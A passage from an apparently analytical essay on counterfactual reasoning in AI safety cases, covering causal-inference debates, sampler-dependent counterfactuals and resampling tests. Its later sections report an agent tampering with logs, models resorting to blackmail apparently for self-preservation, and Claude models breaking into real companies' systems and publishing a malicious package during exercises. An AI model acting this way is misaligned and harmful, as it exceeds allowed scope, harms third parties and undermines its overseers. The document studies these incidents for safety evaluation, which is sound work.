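- It is statistically independent of other causes of tampering, such as the difficulty of the task.

Nothing in this definition requires a human being, and Woodward allows interventions that nobody could carry out in practice.

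He calls a relationship invariant if it continues to hold when someone intervenes on the variables in it. It needn't hold everywhere. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it until the weight is too great, and within that range we can say how far it would have stretched under a weight that nobody hung on it. A correlation alone doesn't justify such a claim. In the deployment logs described earlier, sessions with the notice had more tampering because administrators put the notice on hard tasks. That pattern would disappear if the notice were assigned at random, so we can't use it to predict what happens when somebody changes the condition. If a relationship has held when testers changed the condition themselves, we have reason to think it doesn't depend on how the condition came about, and we can apply it to a new case within the range they tested.

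The strength of the support therefore depends on the range of conditions over which the relationship holds. Experiments with a notice in ordinary coding sessions support claims about other ordinary coding sessions. They give little support to claims about a session in which the agent could do irreversible damage, unless the developer has a separate argument that the relationship extends that far. When chance affects the outcome, a rate stays invariant, so Woodward's account firmly supports a claim about how often the agent would tamper when the notice is present, but gives much weaker support to a claim about one past run.

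Both sides can draw on Woodward. Pearl's models define causal claims through interventions, and Dawid cites Woodward when he describes his own approach as "closely aligned" with this view of causes. But Dawid rejects the further step of pairing the outcomes of two incompatible interventions on the same case.

### Keeping potential outcomes, dropping cross-world assumptions

The statistician Thomas Richardson and the epidemiologist James Robins take an intermediate position. They keep the symbols Y_0 and Y_1 but restrict what anyone may assume about them. Claims about outcomes can be single-world or cross-world. A single-world claim concerns outcomes under one set of conditions, so one experiment could sample those outcomes. For example, "If every session carried the notice, 3.5% would end in tampering." A cross-world claim concerns the same case's outcomes under two incompatible conditions.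 For example, "In 2.5% of sessions, the agent would tamper without the notice but not with it."

Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, object to a common assumption about Pearl's models. Each variable in such a model has an error term, which stands for all the influences on it that the model leaves out, and users commonly assume that these error terms are independent of each other. Richardson and Robins say that nobody can test this assumption, that it brings in an enormous number of further assumptions that most purposes don't require, and that it lets analysts calculate quantities that no randomised experiment on the same variables could check. In their own diagrams, each assumption concerns what happens under a single intervention.

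In practice, this brings them close to Dawid. Suppose an analyst wants to use deployment logs to estimate how often the agent would tamper if every session carried the notice. The analyst must assume that the agent would respond to the notice no differently in the sessions that carried it than in the rest. This is a single-world assumption, and Dawid has an equivalent. A stronger version makes the assumption jointly about the outcomes with and without the notice. Dawid has no equivalent for that version and says that applications don't need one.

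Richardson and Robins found a gap in Dawid's earlier theory, under which logs were trustworthy if the rates in them matched the rates under intervention. Suppose administrators put the notice on harder tasks, and the tester's method of adding the notice happens to make tasks harder by the same amount. The rates would match by coincidence, and the logs would count as trustworthy. An analyst can detect this by also considering what the administrators would have chosen in the sessions where the tester overrode them. Dawid's 2021 version includes a variable for that choice.

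Dawid says that the administrator's intended choice is settled before anyone intervenes, so it is the same whether or not someone does. Richardson and Robins reply that if this variable can belong to both situations, the outcomes can too. Their argument shows that the notation is consistent, but it doesn't seem to show that the pair of outcomes is real. The intention belongs to both situations because it comes before they diverge, whereas the outcomes come afterwards. Two runs of an agent can likewise share a transcript until the notice appears and then have unrelated random draws.

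### Which patients to treat

The argument resumed over personalised medicine. Scott Mueller and Pearl proposed that doctors should consider, as well as recovery rates, the probability that a patient would recover only if treated (benefit) and the probability that a patient would recover only if untreated (harm). Both are cross-world quantities. Dawid and Senn call the proposal "dangerously misguided".

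They discuss an example of Mueller and Pearl's in which a trial gives the same result for women and for men. With treatment 49% recover, and without it 21% do. From the trial alone, the probability of benefit could be anything from 28% to 49%, and the probability of harm anything from 0% to 21%. Mueller and Pearl then add records of patients who chose for themselves. In this example, the combined data happen to fix both probabilities exactly:

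| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Recover if everyone is treated | 49% | 49% |
| Recover if nobody is treated | 21% | 21% |
| Recover if patients choose | 40% | 70% |
| Probability of benefit | 28% | 49% |
| Probability of harm | 0% | 21% |

Mueller and Pearl argue that their approach reveals a real difference the trial hides, which is that treatment never harms a woman but harms about one man in five. Dawid and Senn ask what a doctor should do with this information. A cautious doctor might decide to treat only when the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm. For men, the probability of benefit is 49% and three times the probability of harm is 63%, so they would go untreated. Then 21% of them would recover, when 49% could have with treatment. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical.

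They are right about that rule, but their own figures show that men do better choosing for themselves than if all of them are treated. When men choose, 70% recover. Men who want the treatment never recover without it, and men who don't want it never recover with it. A doctor who noticed the 21% probability of harm would have good reason to look for a way to tell the two groups apart. Dawid and Senn would use a man's preference as soon as the doctor knew it, because recovery rates among men with that preference are ordinary rates that involve no counterfactuals. In this example, counterfactual reasoning is useful for raising the question of how to tell the groups apart, but it isn't needed to answer it.

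The calculation also assumes that the patients in the trial are the same sort of people as those in the records. Dawid and Senn consider this highly implausible. They cite TARGET, an arthritis trial with two nearly identical parts. The patients in one part differed substantially from those in the other at the start, and even patients who took the same drug, lumiracoxib, had different results in the two parts. Developers who combine test results with deployment logs should expect similar trouble.

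Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, trace the disagreement to two meanings of "harm". Counterfactual harm happens when a treated patient does worse than that same patient would have done untreated. Interventionist harm happens when a patient gets a treatment with a worse expected result than the alternative, given what the doctor knows about the patient. The term "interventionist" is unfortunate here because Woodward's interventionism gives counterfactuals a meaning, while Sarvet and Stensrud's interventionist approach does without them.

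Sarvet and Stensrud don't endorse either approach, but they show that a policy that gives extra weight to avoiding counterfactual harm will in general let more people die, because it accepts some deaths in order to avoid others. Its defenders can reply that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that patients almost never learn whether the treatment harmed them in this sense, so nobody could check by direct observation whether the policy had achieved its aim. If the two kinds of error carry equal weight, the choice depends only on rates that a trial can measure.

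Most safety cases are on the easier side of this line. If the goal is to keep the yearly probability of a catastrophe below some threshold, it makes no difference whether a safeguard prevents 25 incidents and provokes none or prevents 60 and provokes 35. The difference would matter if a regulator held developers to a stricter standard for incidents that their own safeguards caused.

### Counterfactuals without determinism

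The philosopher Sander Beckers proposes a compromise in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025). He agrees with Dawid that a model should contain only variables that stand for something real, but also with Pearl that counterfactuals can still have definite probabilities.

Beckers disputes Pearl's assumption that anyone can make a model with chance in it deterministic by adding the missing causes. He argues that these causes may not exist, even in a deterministic world. Suppose a dial has three settings and no finer detail, and a screen shows the setting. A scientist describes the dial only as "at 1" or "not at 1". When it isn't at 1, the screen may show 2 or 3, and this description doesn't determine which. Pearl's method would add a variable to determine it. But that variable would also need to have different values when the dial is at 1, where there is no real difference for them to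 describe.

Beckers argues that it isn't enough to ask the scientist to describe the dial better, because nobody has a non-circular rule for telling when a description is good enough. He adds that many useful concepts, such as inflation or civil war, have no agreed translation into finer detail.

Beckers's own proposal applies to causally complete models, which leave out no real cause of the outcome. He argues that in such a model, the outcome of one run gives no information about what chance would have produced under the other condition. The probability of the counterfactual is then just the ordinary rate under that condition. In the aspirin example where everyone has the same chances, the probability that Monday's headache would have persisted without aspirin is 50%. Pearl's repeated experiment gives the same number, so on Beckers's account that experiment was the right test after all.

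Beckers says this applies well to AI systems, because people built them and can list what goes into them. Suppose the testers started every rerun from the exact starting context of the session that went wrong. The agent tampered in 3.5% of the runs with the notice, so there is a 96.5% probability that it wouldn't have tampered in that session if the notice had been there. The developer could measure this number and put it in a safety case.

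On this reading, "the notice would probably have prevented it" is true mainly because the agent rarely tampers from that start anyway. A fresh run without the notice would also have been clean 94% of the time. A reviewer should ask for the rate of clean runs both with and without the notice.

The answer also depends on the model being complete. Suppose the 6% and 3.5% are averages over equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, with the rates from the earlier logs: 10% and 6% on hard tasks, 2% and 1% on easy ones. The probability that the incident happened on a hard task is then 0.05 ÷ 0.06, or 83%. With the notice, the expected rate of tampering is therefore 0.83 × 6% + 0.17 × 1%, or about 5.2% rather than 3.5%. Beckers acknowledges that complete models may be very hard to find in practice, which limits the use of his proposal.

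One could object that a language model isn't really random. The computer gets its random numbers from a deterministic program, so a tester could save them and replay the session with the notice added, which would give a yes or no answer. Beckers says that people usually ignore this program as an implementation detail. That seems right for a safety case, because two sampling programs can produce every piece of text with the same probabilities and still lead to opposite answers about the same run.

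### What both sides accept

Everyone in this dispute agrees that hypothetical claims are meaningful and that experiments can test them. They all distinguish observing a condition from setting it. They also agree that an experiment which puts each case under only one condition doesn't by itself show how the outcomes under the two conditions are related.

They still disagree about the developer's sentence after the incident, "the notice would have prevented it". Pearl would say the sentence is either true or false, and that the rates of 6% and 3.5% put the probability that it is true between 42% and 100%. Beckers would put that probability at 96.5%, if the reruns captured everything that mattered. Richardson and Robins would let the developer write the sentence, but not settle whether it is true with an assumption that no experiment could check. Dawid would ask what decision depends on it.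 If the decision is whether to keep the notice, he would use the two rates and leave the sentence out. If the decision is who should pay for the damage, he would accept that it requires counterfactual reasoning and want the assumptions stated.

A developer can write "with the notice, the agent will tamper in about 3.5% of sessions like this one, compared with 6% without it" without taking a side on whether counterfactual claims are meaningful.

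## Which counterfactual probabilities experiments can settle

A developer writing a new safety case can often replace a doubtful claim with a rate. A reviewer has to assess the claims already in the document, and needs to know which of them an experiment could settle. That is a mathematical question, and people who disagree about what counterfactuals mean can agree on the answer.

### Observing, intervening and comparing worlds

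Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. At the first we observe what happens, at the second we set a condition and see what follows, and at the third we compare what happened in a case with what would have happened in the same case under another condition. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the levels with an invented disease. A quarter of people are naturally resistant to it. A drug saves all resistant people who take it, but everyone else who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant people survive and 30% of the others do. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant people show.

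Because Bareinboim and colleagues wrote down the whole mechanism, they can calculate an answer at every level:

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | How many of those who took the drug survived? | 74%, against 32% of those who did not take it |
| Intervening | How many would survive if everyone took it? | 25%, against 40% if nobody did |
| Comparing worlds | Of those who went without it and died, how many would it have saved? | 2% |

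Someone with only the hospital's records would think the drug worked. A randomised trial would show that it does harm on average, but the trial wouldn't reveal the 2%, because nobody can bring the dead patients back and treat them.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for all but a negligible share of possible mechanisms, data from one level leave questions at the next level open. More data of the same sort doesn't help. To move up a level, an analyst has to add assumptions about how the system works.

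Those assumptions are easier to check at some levels than at others. For example, a coin-toss experiment can check the earlier estimates from deployment logs of how the logging notice affects tampering. No experiment can check an assumption that links one run's outcomes under two conditions, and such an assumption can be hard even to notice. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) gives the example of an equation in which the outcome equals the treatment plus an error. If each person has a single error that stays the same under every treatment, we can calculate from their outcome under one treatment exactly what it would have been under another, but we can't do this if each treatment has its own error. Silva calls the difference between the two versions "undetectable by experiment". A reviewer who finds such an equation in a safety case should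 ask whether the same error term appears under both conditions.

### What "testable" means

Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, first presented in 2007, give a procedure for deciding whether a counterfactual claim is testable, meaning that the results of all possible experiments, together with a causal diagram, determine its probability. The diagram shows which variables directly affect which others. We can calculate the probability of a testable claim, but we may still be unable to say whether the claim is true of a particular case.

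Some claims about the past pass this test. Take the 1,000 logged sessions from earlier, half with the notice and half without. There were 25 incidents of tampering in the sessions with the notice and 18 in those without. How many incidents would the 500 sessions without the notice have had if they had carried it? In symbols this is P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0), which mixes the condition that held with the one that didn't. Shpitser and Pearl mention that a simple algebraic trick answers questions of this form whenever the condition has only two values. It goes like this:

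1. Suppose a coin-toss experiment on the same sort of sessions finds tampering in 3.5% of those with the notice. If all 1,000 logged sessions had carried it, we would expect 35 incidents.
2. In 500 of those sessions the notice was already there. Setting it to what it already was changes nothing, so they contribute the 25 incidents that the logs record.
3. The other 10 incidents must come from the 500 sessions that had no notice.

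The answer is therefore 10 in 500, or 2%, compared with the actual rate of 3.6%. Calculating it requires both the logs and the experiment. The second step assumes that a notice has the same effect whether an administrator or a tester puts it there.

This method doesn't work when there are three versions of the notice. Suppose some sessions had a long notice, some a short one and some none. An experiment shows how many incidents to expect if every session had the long one. Subtracting the incidents in sessions that did have it leaves the total to expect in the other two groups if they had also had it. The data don't determine how to divide this total between the two groups.

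A question also becomes untestable when it is restricted to sessions with a particular outcome, even if it involves only two conditions. For example, we can't tell how many of the 18 sessions that had no notice and ended in tampering would have been clean with it. We know that the notice would have reduced incidents across all the no-notice sessions from 18 to about 10. But it might have prevented 8 and provoked none, or prevented all 18 and provoked 10 in other sessions. Shpitser and Pearl prove that a claim is untestable in the same way, by finding two causal models that give the same results for every experiment but differ on the claim.

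If we also assume that the notice never provokes tampering, it must have prevented exactly 8 of the 18. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity. Experiments can refute it by finding a group of sessions with more tampering when the notice is present than when it is absent. But they can't confirm it, because the notice may provoke some tampering in every group while preventing more.

For more complicated claims, Shpitser and Pearl's procedure starts with a copy of the causal diagram for each condition in the claim, with the same background factors in every copy. If everything that feeds into a variable is the same in two copies, the variable must have the same value in both, so the analyst merges them. The analyst then breaks the resulting diagram into parts and tries to express each part as the result of an experiment. If a part requires one variable to have two conflicting values,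 the claim isn't testable. Shpitser and Pearl prove that when the procedure fails, no other method can succeed with the same diagram.

A detailed causal diagram can make more claims testable. In one example, a patient took a certain dose of a drug, and a doctor wants to know how likely a symptom would have been at another dose. The drug affects the symptom only through an intermediate variable. One experiment can measure how likely each value of that variable is at the other dose. A second can set the variable directly and record the symptom in patients who would have taken the original dose. Multiplying the two probabilities for each value of the variable, then adding the products, gives the answer. But this calculation assumes that the drug has no direct effect on the symptom, so a reviewer who doubts that assumption should also doubt the answer.

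### What an experiment can sample directly

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, ask whether an experimenter can sample a counterfactual quantity directly instead of calculating it from other data. They call a quantity realizable if some sequence of physical steps would produce such samples. They assume a unit can go through any one mechanism at most once. For example, a patient who has taken a drug may have built up a tolerance, so a second dose in effect tests a new patient.

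Even with this restriction, Raghavan and Bareinboim point out that experimenters can sometimes record the choice someone would have made before overriding it with a coin toss. An ordinary coin toss leaves that choice unknown. A tester could ask the administrator whether they would add the notice to a session, write down the answer, and then toss a coin to determine whether it is added. The sessions where the administrator said no but the notice was added give a direct estimate of P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0). This also works with three versions of the notice, where the subtraction failed, provided that administrators answer truthfully and that asking them doesn't affect the session.

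Experimenters can also change the input to one part of a system while leaving the rest alone. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine an AI model that issues speeding tickets from traffic-camera footage. Auditors suspect that it penalises certain car colours. But colour may also affect speed, because pedestrians and other drivers react to a red car, so giving drivers red or blue cars at random would mix the two effects. The auditors therefore film a blue car and recolour it red in the footage. The traffic reacts to a blue car and the model to a red one, each only once, so the sample combines two conditions that no single car could satisfy.

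This technique suits systems built around language models because testers control what text each component receives. Suppose the agent and its monitor both normally read the logging notice. A tester can keep the notice in the agent's input, remove it from the monitor's, and measure how often the monitor catches what the agent does.

The method can't produce the pair Y_0 and Y_1 for a single run, because the agent would have to go through the same run twice with different text. We can now sort some claims that a developer might make after an incident:

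| Claim | What would settle its probability |
|---|---|
| "With the notice, 3.5% of sessions will end in tampering" | Sessions in which a coin toss decides whether to include the notice |
| "With the notice, the 500 sessions that lacked it would have had about 10 incidents" | The same experiment plus the logs, or coin tosses that override a recorded choice |
| "A monitor that hadn't seen the notice would catch 90% of the tampering by an agent that had" | Sessions in which the agent and the monitor get different text |
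| "The notice would have prevented this incident" | No experiment, unless we add an assumption that links the run's two outcomes |

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) proposes a similar way to sort questions, by whether they concern each outcome separately or several outcomes jointly. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) have since worked out what else analysts can calculate from this new kind of sample. What they can calculate always depends on what the experimenter can do. Park and Lee (2026) use such experiments to choose between actions in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, and therefore state the required capabilities explicitly. A safety case could likewise list the components whose inputs the testers were able to change separately.

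### Which part of a run can testers repeat?

The assumption that nobody can repeat a test on the same unit is too strict for a language model if the unit is a starting point. The model doesn't build up a tolerance, so testers can reuse a starting point under any number of conditions. But the assumption holds if the unit is a run, because a rerun normally has fresh random draws.

This distinction disappears when there is no randomness. Most language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their choices are. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, so a single rerun with an altered prompt shows what it would have done. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, says that everyone accepts this, although in practice the setting does not remove randomness completely. The rerun also requires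 the agent's tools to return what they would have returned at the time of the original run. A reviewer assessing a claim about a past run should therefore first ask what the temperature was.

At higher temperatures, someone has to decide what happens to the random draw when the prompt changes. Suppose an agent is about to delete some old files and has three options: it can ask the user, proceed or stop. The altered prompt adds that a backup exists. The probabilities are:

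| | Ask | Proceed | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual prompt | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Altered prompt | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The agent stopped in the actual run. Would it still have stopped if the prompt had mentioned the backup? If we keep the random draw the same, the answer depends on how the sampler, the program that makes the choice, turns a draw into an option.

### The same draw in two samplers

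One standard method is inverse-transform sampling. The sampler puts the options in a fixed order along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a stretch as long as its probability, draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the option whose stretch contains it. With the options in the order above, the stretches are:

| | Ask | Proceed | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual prompt | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
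| Altered prompt | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |

The agent stopped, so the number was above 0.75. The same number also leads to stopping under the altered prompt, so with this sampler the agent would certainly still have stopped.

Gumbel-max sampling draws a separate random number for each option, adds it to the logarithm of the option's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that the chance of picking each option is exactly its probability.

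The calculation is easier if we treat the choice as a race, which is mathematically equivalent. Each option gets a random waiting time E, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Its finishing time is E divided by its probability, and the option that finishes first is chosen.

1. Call the winning time t. Stop won, so its E was 0.25t. Ask finished later than t, so its E was more than 0.5t. Proceed also finished later, so its E was more than 0.25t.
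2. Now keep every E and change the probabilities. Stop still finishes at 0.25t ÷ 0.25 = t. Ask finishes later than 0.5t ÷ 0.25 = 2t, so it can't win. Proceed finishes at its E divided by 0.5, so it beats stop only if its E is less than 0.5t.
3. We already know that proceed's E is more than 0.25t. An exponential waiting time has no memory: however long it has lasted, the chance that it lasts at least another 0.25t is e^(−0.25t). This is the probability that stop still wins, for a given t.
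4. The winning time t also has an exponential distribution with mean 1, because the three probabilities add up to 1, and it doesn't depend on which option won. The average of e^(−0.25t) over this distribution is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

With a Gumbel-max sampler, the agent would still have stopped with probability 80% and would have proceeded with probability 20%.

Changing the order of the options in the first sampler gives a third answer. If the order is ask, stop, proceed, then stopping under the actual prompt means the number was between 0.5 and 0.75. Under the altered prompt, proceed covers everything from 0.5 to 1, so the agent would certainly have proceeded.

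All these samplers produce exactly the rates in the first table, so you couldn't tell them apart with any number of ordinary runs. A company that replayed the saved draw with the altered prompt would therefore learn something about its sampler, but nothing about how risky the agent is.

### Text generated from reused draws

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a tool that reuses draws in this way. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model picks one at a time. They found that setting the same random seed isn't enough, because a rerun that starts partway through a reply also restarts the sequence of random numbers, so its tokens get different numbers than they did in the original. Their tool therefore saves the state of the random number generator at every position.

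In one demonstration, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a magic island and ends in tears. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh random draws, the story soon diverged from the first version. With the original draws, it followed the first version for longer but ended with Maeve kissing a lost love. Even when the draws are the same, a small change in the text can alter the probabilities enough to change a later word choice. After that, the draw that picked a verb in one version may pick a name in the other, so it's unclear what keeping the draw fixed means. The tool compares single replies, and the problem would be worse for an agent's run, which may involve hundreds of steps.

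Chatzi and colleagues also tested the method on 2,000 questions from real conversations, making two one-token changes to each reply. Reused draws gave text closer to the original than fresh draws did, and the Gumbel-max sampler stayed closer than inverse-transform sampling. These results confirm that the method works as designed, but they can't show that the regenerated text is what the model would have written, because there is no independent record to compare it with.

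Chatzi and colleagues chose Gumbel-max sampling because it has a property called counterfactual stability. Under this property, a change in the prompt can't switch the outcome to an alternative unless it raises that alternative's probability relative to that of the actual outcome. In the files example, the probability of asking halved while that of stopping stayed the same, so the agent couldn't have switched from stopping to asking. It could have switched to proceeding, whose probability doubled. The property seems reasonable, but it is compatible with any probability of stopping from 0 to 100%, so the figure of 80% comes from the particular sampler. They acknowledge that the data don't determine the counterfactual text until someone specifies a sampler, and that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

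*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a related method that needs no saved draws. It samples draws that could have produced an existing text, then reuses them. This makes it easier to apply to old transcripts, but the result still depends on the choice of a Gumbel-max sampler.

Reusing draws can also bias a safety case. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this kind of method always raises the probability of the token the model actually picked. Here it raises the probability of stopping from 25% to 80%. Suppose a developer collects transcripts in which the agent behaved well and reuses their draws to ask what the agent would have done under a more tempting prompt. The results will make the agent look safer than it is, because the developer has selected lucky draws. If the developer included every transcript, good and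 bad, the average would return to the ordinary rate.

### Beckers's case for simply running the model again

If the probability of a counterfactual is just the ordinary rate, as Beckers holds, evaluators can use a much simpler method. They can find out what the model might have done with another prompt by running it with that prompt. In the files example, this gives a 25% probability that the agent would still have stopped.

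His argument relies on the fact that these models choose each new token based on all the text before it, so changing the prompt changes the input to every later choice. On his account of chance, nothing from the actual run then carries over. The method needs no access to the sampler, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders can use but not inspect.

Beckers explains why he ignores the details of the sampler by imagining one that takes its seed from the clock. If someone used the model on Tuesday, "What would it have answered to the other prompt?" could have an entirely different answer from "What would it have answered to the other prompt on Wednesday?" People who talk about a model's behaviour don't mean to include the effect of the clock.

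This seems right about what people mean, but the simple method also has an awkward consequence. Beckers describes a model that gives each of 1,000 outputs with equal probability, whatever the prompt. It gave output 1. Under the simple method, the probability that it would still have given output 1 with a different prompt is one in 1,000, even though the prompt has no effect. As with the notice earlier, a figure from this method means little without the rate under the original prompt for comparison.

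For people who want stability, Beckers offers a version that needs no particular sampler. It removes the outcomes that stability forbids and rescales the rest. For the agent that stopped, it removes asking, which leaves a probability of 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 33%, that the agent would still have stopped under the altered prompt, and 67% that it would have proceeded. But this version doesn't fit the measured rates. The probability of proceeding under the altered prompt would be 50% for an agent that had asked and 100% for one that had proceeded. Weighting all three figures by how often each action happens under the actual prompt gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.25 × 100% + 0.25 × 67%, or about 67%, yet the agent proceeds in only 50% of runs with the altered prompt. Beckers's simple method and all the samplers above match the measured rate. He presents the stability rule as a deliberate bias for special purposes,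 and a safety case isn't a suitable one.

The disagreement is about how much the actual run and the imagined one have in common. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, let the modeller specify this, anywhere from complete independence to complete synchronisation. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) likewise separates the parts of a causal model that experiments can typically test from a counterfactual part that it calls "arbitrary and unfalsifiable". The modeller does not have to estimate that part and has "only to make a choice". So a developer who writes that an agent would have stopped with probability 80% has chosen that figure by choosing a sampler. The 25% is a measured rate, but even it is an answer about the past run only if we accept Beckers's view that nothing carries over from the actual run to the imagined one.

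Reused draws are useful in testing. Beckers notes that Chatzi's group later used them to compare models with fewer samples. Suppose the notice reduces tampering from 6% to 3.5%, and testers want to measure that reduction by running the agent in pairs, once with the notice and once without. With independent draws, much of the difference within each pair is due to chance, and using the same draws for both runs cancels out some of that chance variation. In the best case, where the notice never provokes tampering under the shared draws, the testers need only about a quarter as many pairs for the same precision. The reduction will probably be smaller for long runs that soon diverge. The average difference between the two conditions is the same whichever sampler the testers use, so here the choice affects only how many pairs they need.

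## Testing a claim by changing the condition and rerunning the model

After an incident, a developer usually has a full record of the run, including the instructions, every tool result and often the model's written reasoning. A tester can load this record up to a chosen point, with or without edits, and have the model continue from there repeatedly. This method, called resampling, measures how often the model acts in a given way and how an edit affects that rate. In 2026 Anthropic used it to check its explanation of why its models had attacked real computer systems, and then withdrew the explanation.

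### How to run the test

A single run can mislead even a careful investigator. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. The models' reasoning contains sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which most readers would take for the motive. The researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 new continuations from each sentence. Removing the sentences about survival barely changed what the models did. Sentences in which the model worked out a plan had more effect.

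To test a claim from a safety case in this way:

1. Choose the restart point. Everything before it stays in the model's context, so this choice decides what the test holds fixed. Restarting before the agent has a plan shows whether the changed condition would keep it from making one. Restarting later shows whether the condition would make it drop a plan it has already begun.
2. Change one thing, such as a line in a tool result, and record the exact words.
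3. Keep a control. Rerun the model from the unedited record too. If the edit adds text, also run a version that adds neutral text in the same place.
4. Sample many continuations of each version, and decide beforehand how many steps each may take. An agent needs replies from its tools, and since nobody should repeat an attack on a real system, another model usually has to invent them.
5. Grade every continuation for the outcome in the claim. Another model normally does this as well, so people should check a sample by hand.
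6. Report the rate for each version, the number of continuations and the margin of error.

Continuations cost money, so testers may be tempted to run too few. For example, the coding agent tampers in 6% of runs without the logging notice and 3.5% with it, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. With 1,000 runs of each, that difference has a 95% margin of error of about 2 points either way, which is just small enough to show that the notice reduces tampering. With 100 runs of each, the margin is about 6 points, and the tester couldn't tell whether the notice reduced tampering or increased it.

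If a tester removes a condition but restarts the model too late, the reasoning that is kept can still carry the condition's influence. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they deleted the hint, kept the first part of the reasoning and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. So a tester who wants to know what an agent would have done without an instruction has to restart it from a point before it read the instruction, even if this means rerunning the whole session.

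### The explanation Anthropic gave in July

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises, a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on.

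Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository most people use to install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target and broke into an unrelated company's system, then recognised that the company was real and stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one.

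Anthropic wrote that the models treated these systems as part of the exercise because they believed the systems were simulated. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). The evidence was mainly the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

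This explanation implies a claim about runs that nobody observed, that the models would have left these systems alone if they had known the systems were real. Opus 4.7 was already an exception in July, since it had recognised the company as real and carried on. For the other two models, the claim was plausible but untested.

Testers can influence what a model knows only indirectly, by changing what it reads. They might give it better evidence, tell it that a system is real, or remind it which systems it may touch. Each change tests a different version of the claim, and the results differed.

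### What stopped Mythos 5 and what did not

In September, Anthropic reported reruns from several points in the Mythos 5 record of almost 1,900 actions. At action 58, the model was finding out what it could reach and had not yet done anything harmful. At action 67, it was about to commit to publishing the package. In one experiment, the researchers edited the preceding tool result or added a new one to make the systems look more clearly real or simulated, then let the model take five more turns. They also tried putting a blunt statement in a tool result and, close to the harmful actions, a reminder in a user message.

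| If, at that point... | Result of the reruns | Would it have stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| the evidence had looked more real | From action 67, out-of-scope actions stayed at about 45% | No more often than without the change |
| a tool result had stated outright that the host was live on the public internet | 0% uploaded the package by the original route, but 22% looked for a simulated alternative | Yes for that route, but not always for the plan |
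| a user message had just reminded it which systems were in scope | 90% stopped, compared with 0% without a reminder | Usually |
| the same reminder had come three turns earlier | 40% stopped | Less than half the time |

The model noticed the more realistic evidence. Starting from action 67, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of the unedited reruns and 88% of those with the more realistic evidence. If the 88% and the 45% that included an out-of-scope action come from the same set of reruns, then in at least 33% of them (88 + 45 − 100) the model both wrote that the target might be real and acted out of scope. Over five turns, at least, the model's doubts about the simulation made little difference to what it did.

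Mythos 5 held back in the other 55% of reruns. On its own, that would have looked like caution, but the model held back about as often when nothing was changed.

The 45% also depends on what the graders counted. In another experiment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from the same action to compare it with other models, and looked only at the next turn. Mythos 5 went ahead about 77% of the time. The two experiments presumably defined going ahead differently. Anthropic says it trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, which seems the right way to read all of these results.

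The blunt statement that the host was real tests the version of the claim closest to the July explanation. The results partly support that version, because the model never used the original route after reading the statement. But in 22% of reruns, it settled on another real place to publish malicious software. A model that is looking for a simulated place and is bad at recognizing one may well do this, but it is hard to count those reruns as standing down.

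The reminder quickly became less effective. The model stopped in 55% of reruns with one turn between the reminder and the action, and in 45% with two. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction it has already read.

Anthropic suggested in July that the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. The reruns don't test that, because the model got the reminder only when it was already close to the harmful act. A rule in the original prompt might have less effect by then because it would be far back in the context, but it might also have kept the model from ever making the plan. Testing this would require rerunning the model from the beginning. In simulated exercises that did state a scope, Mythos 5 still took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs.

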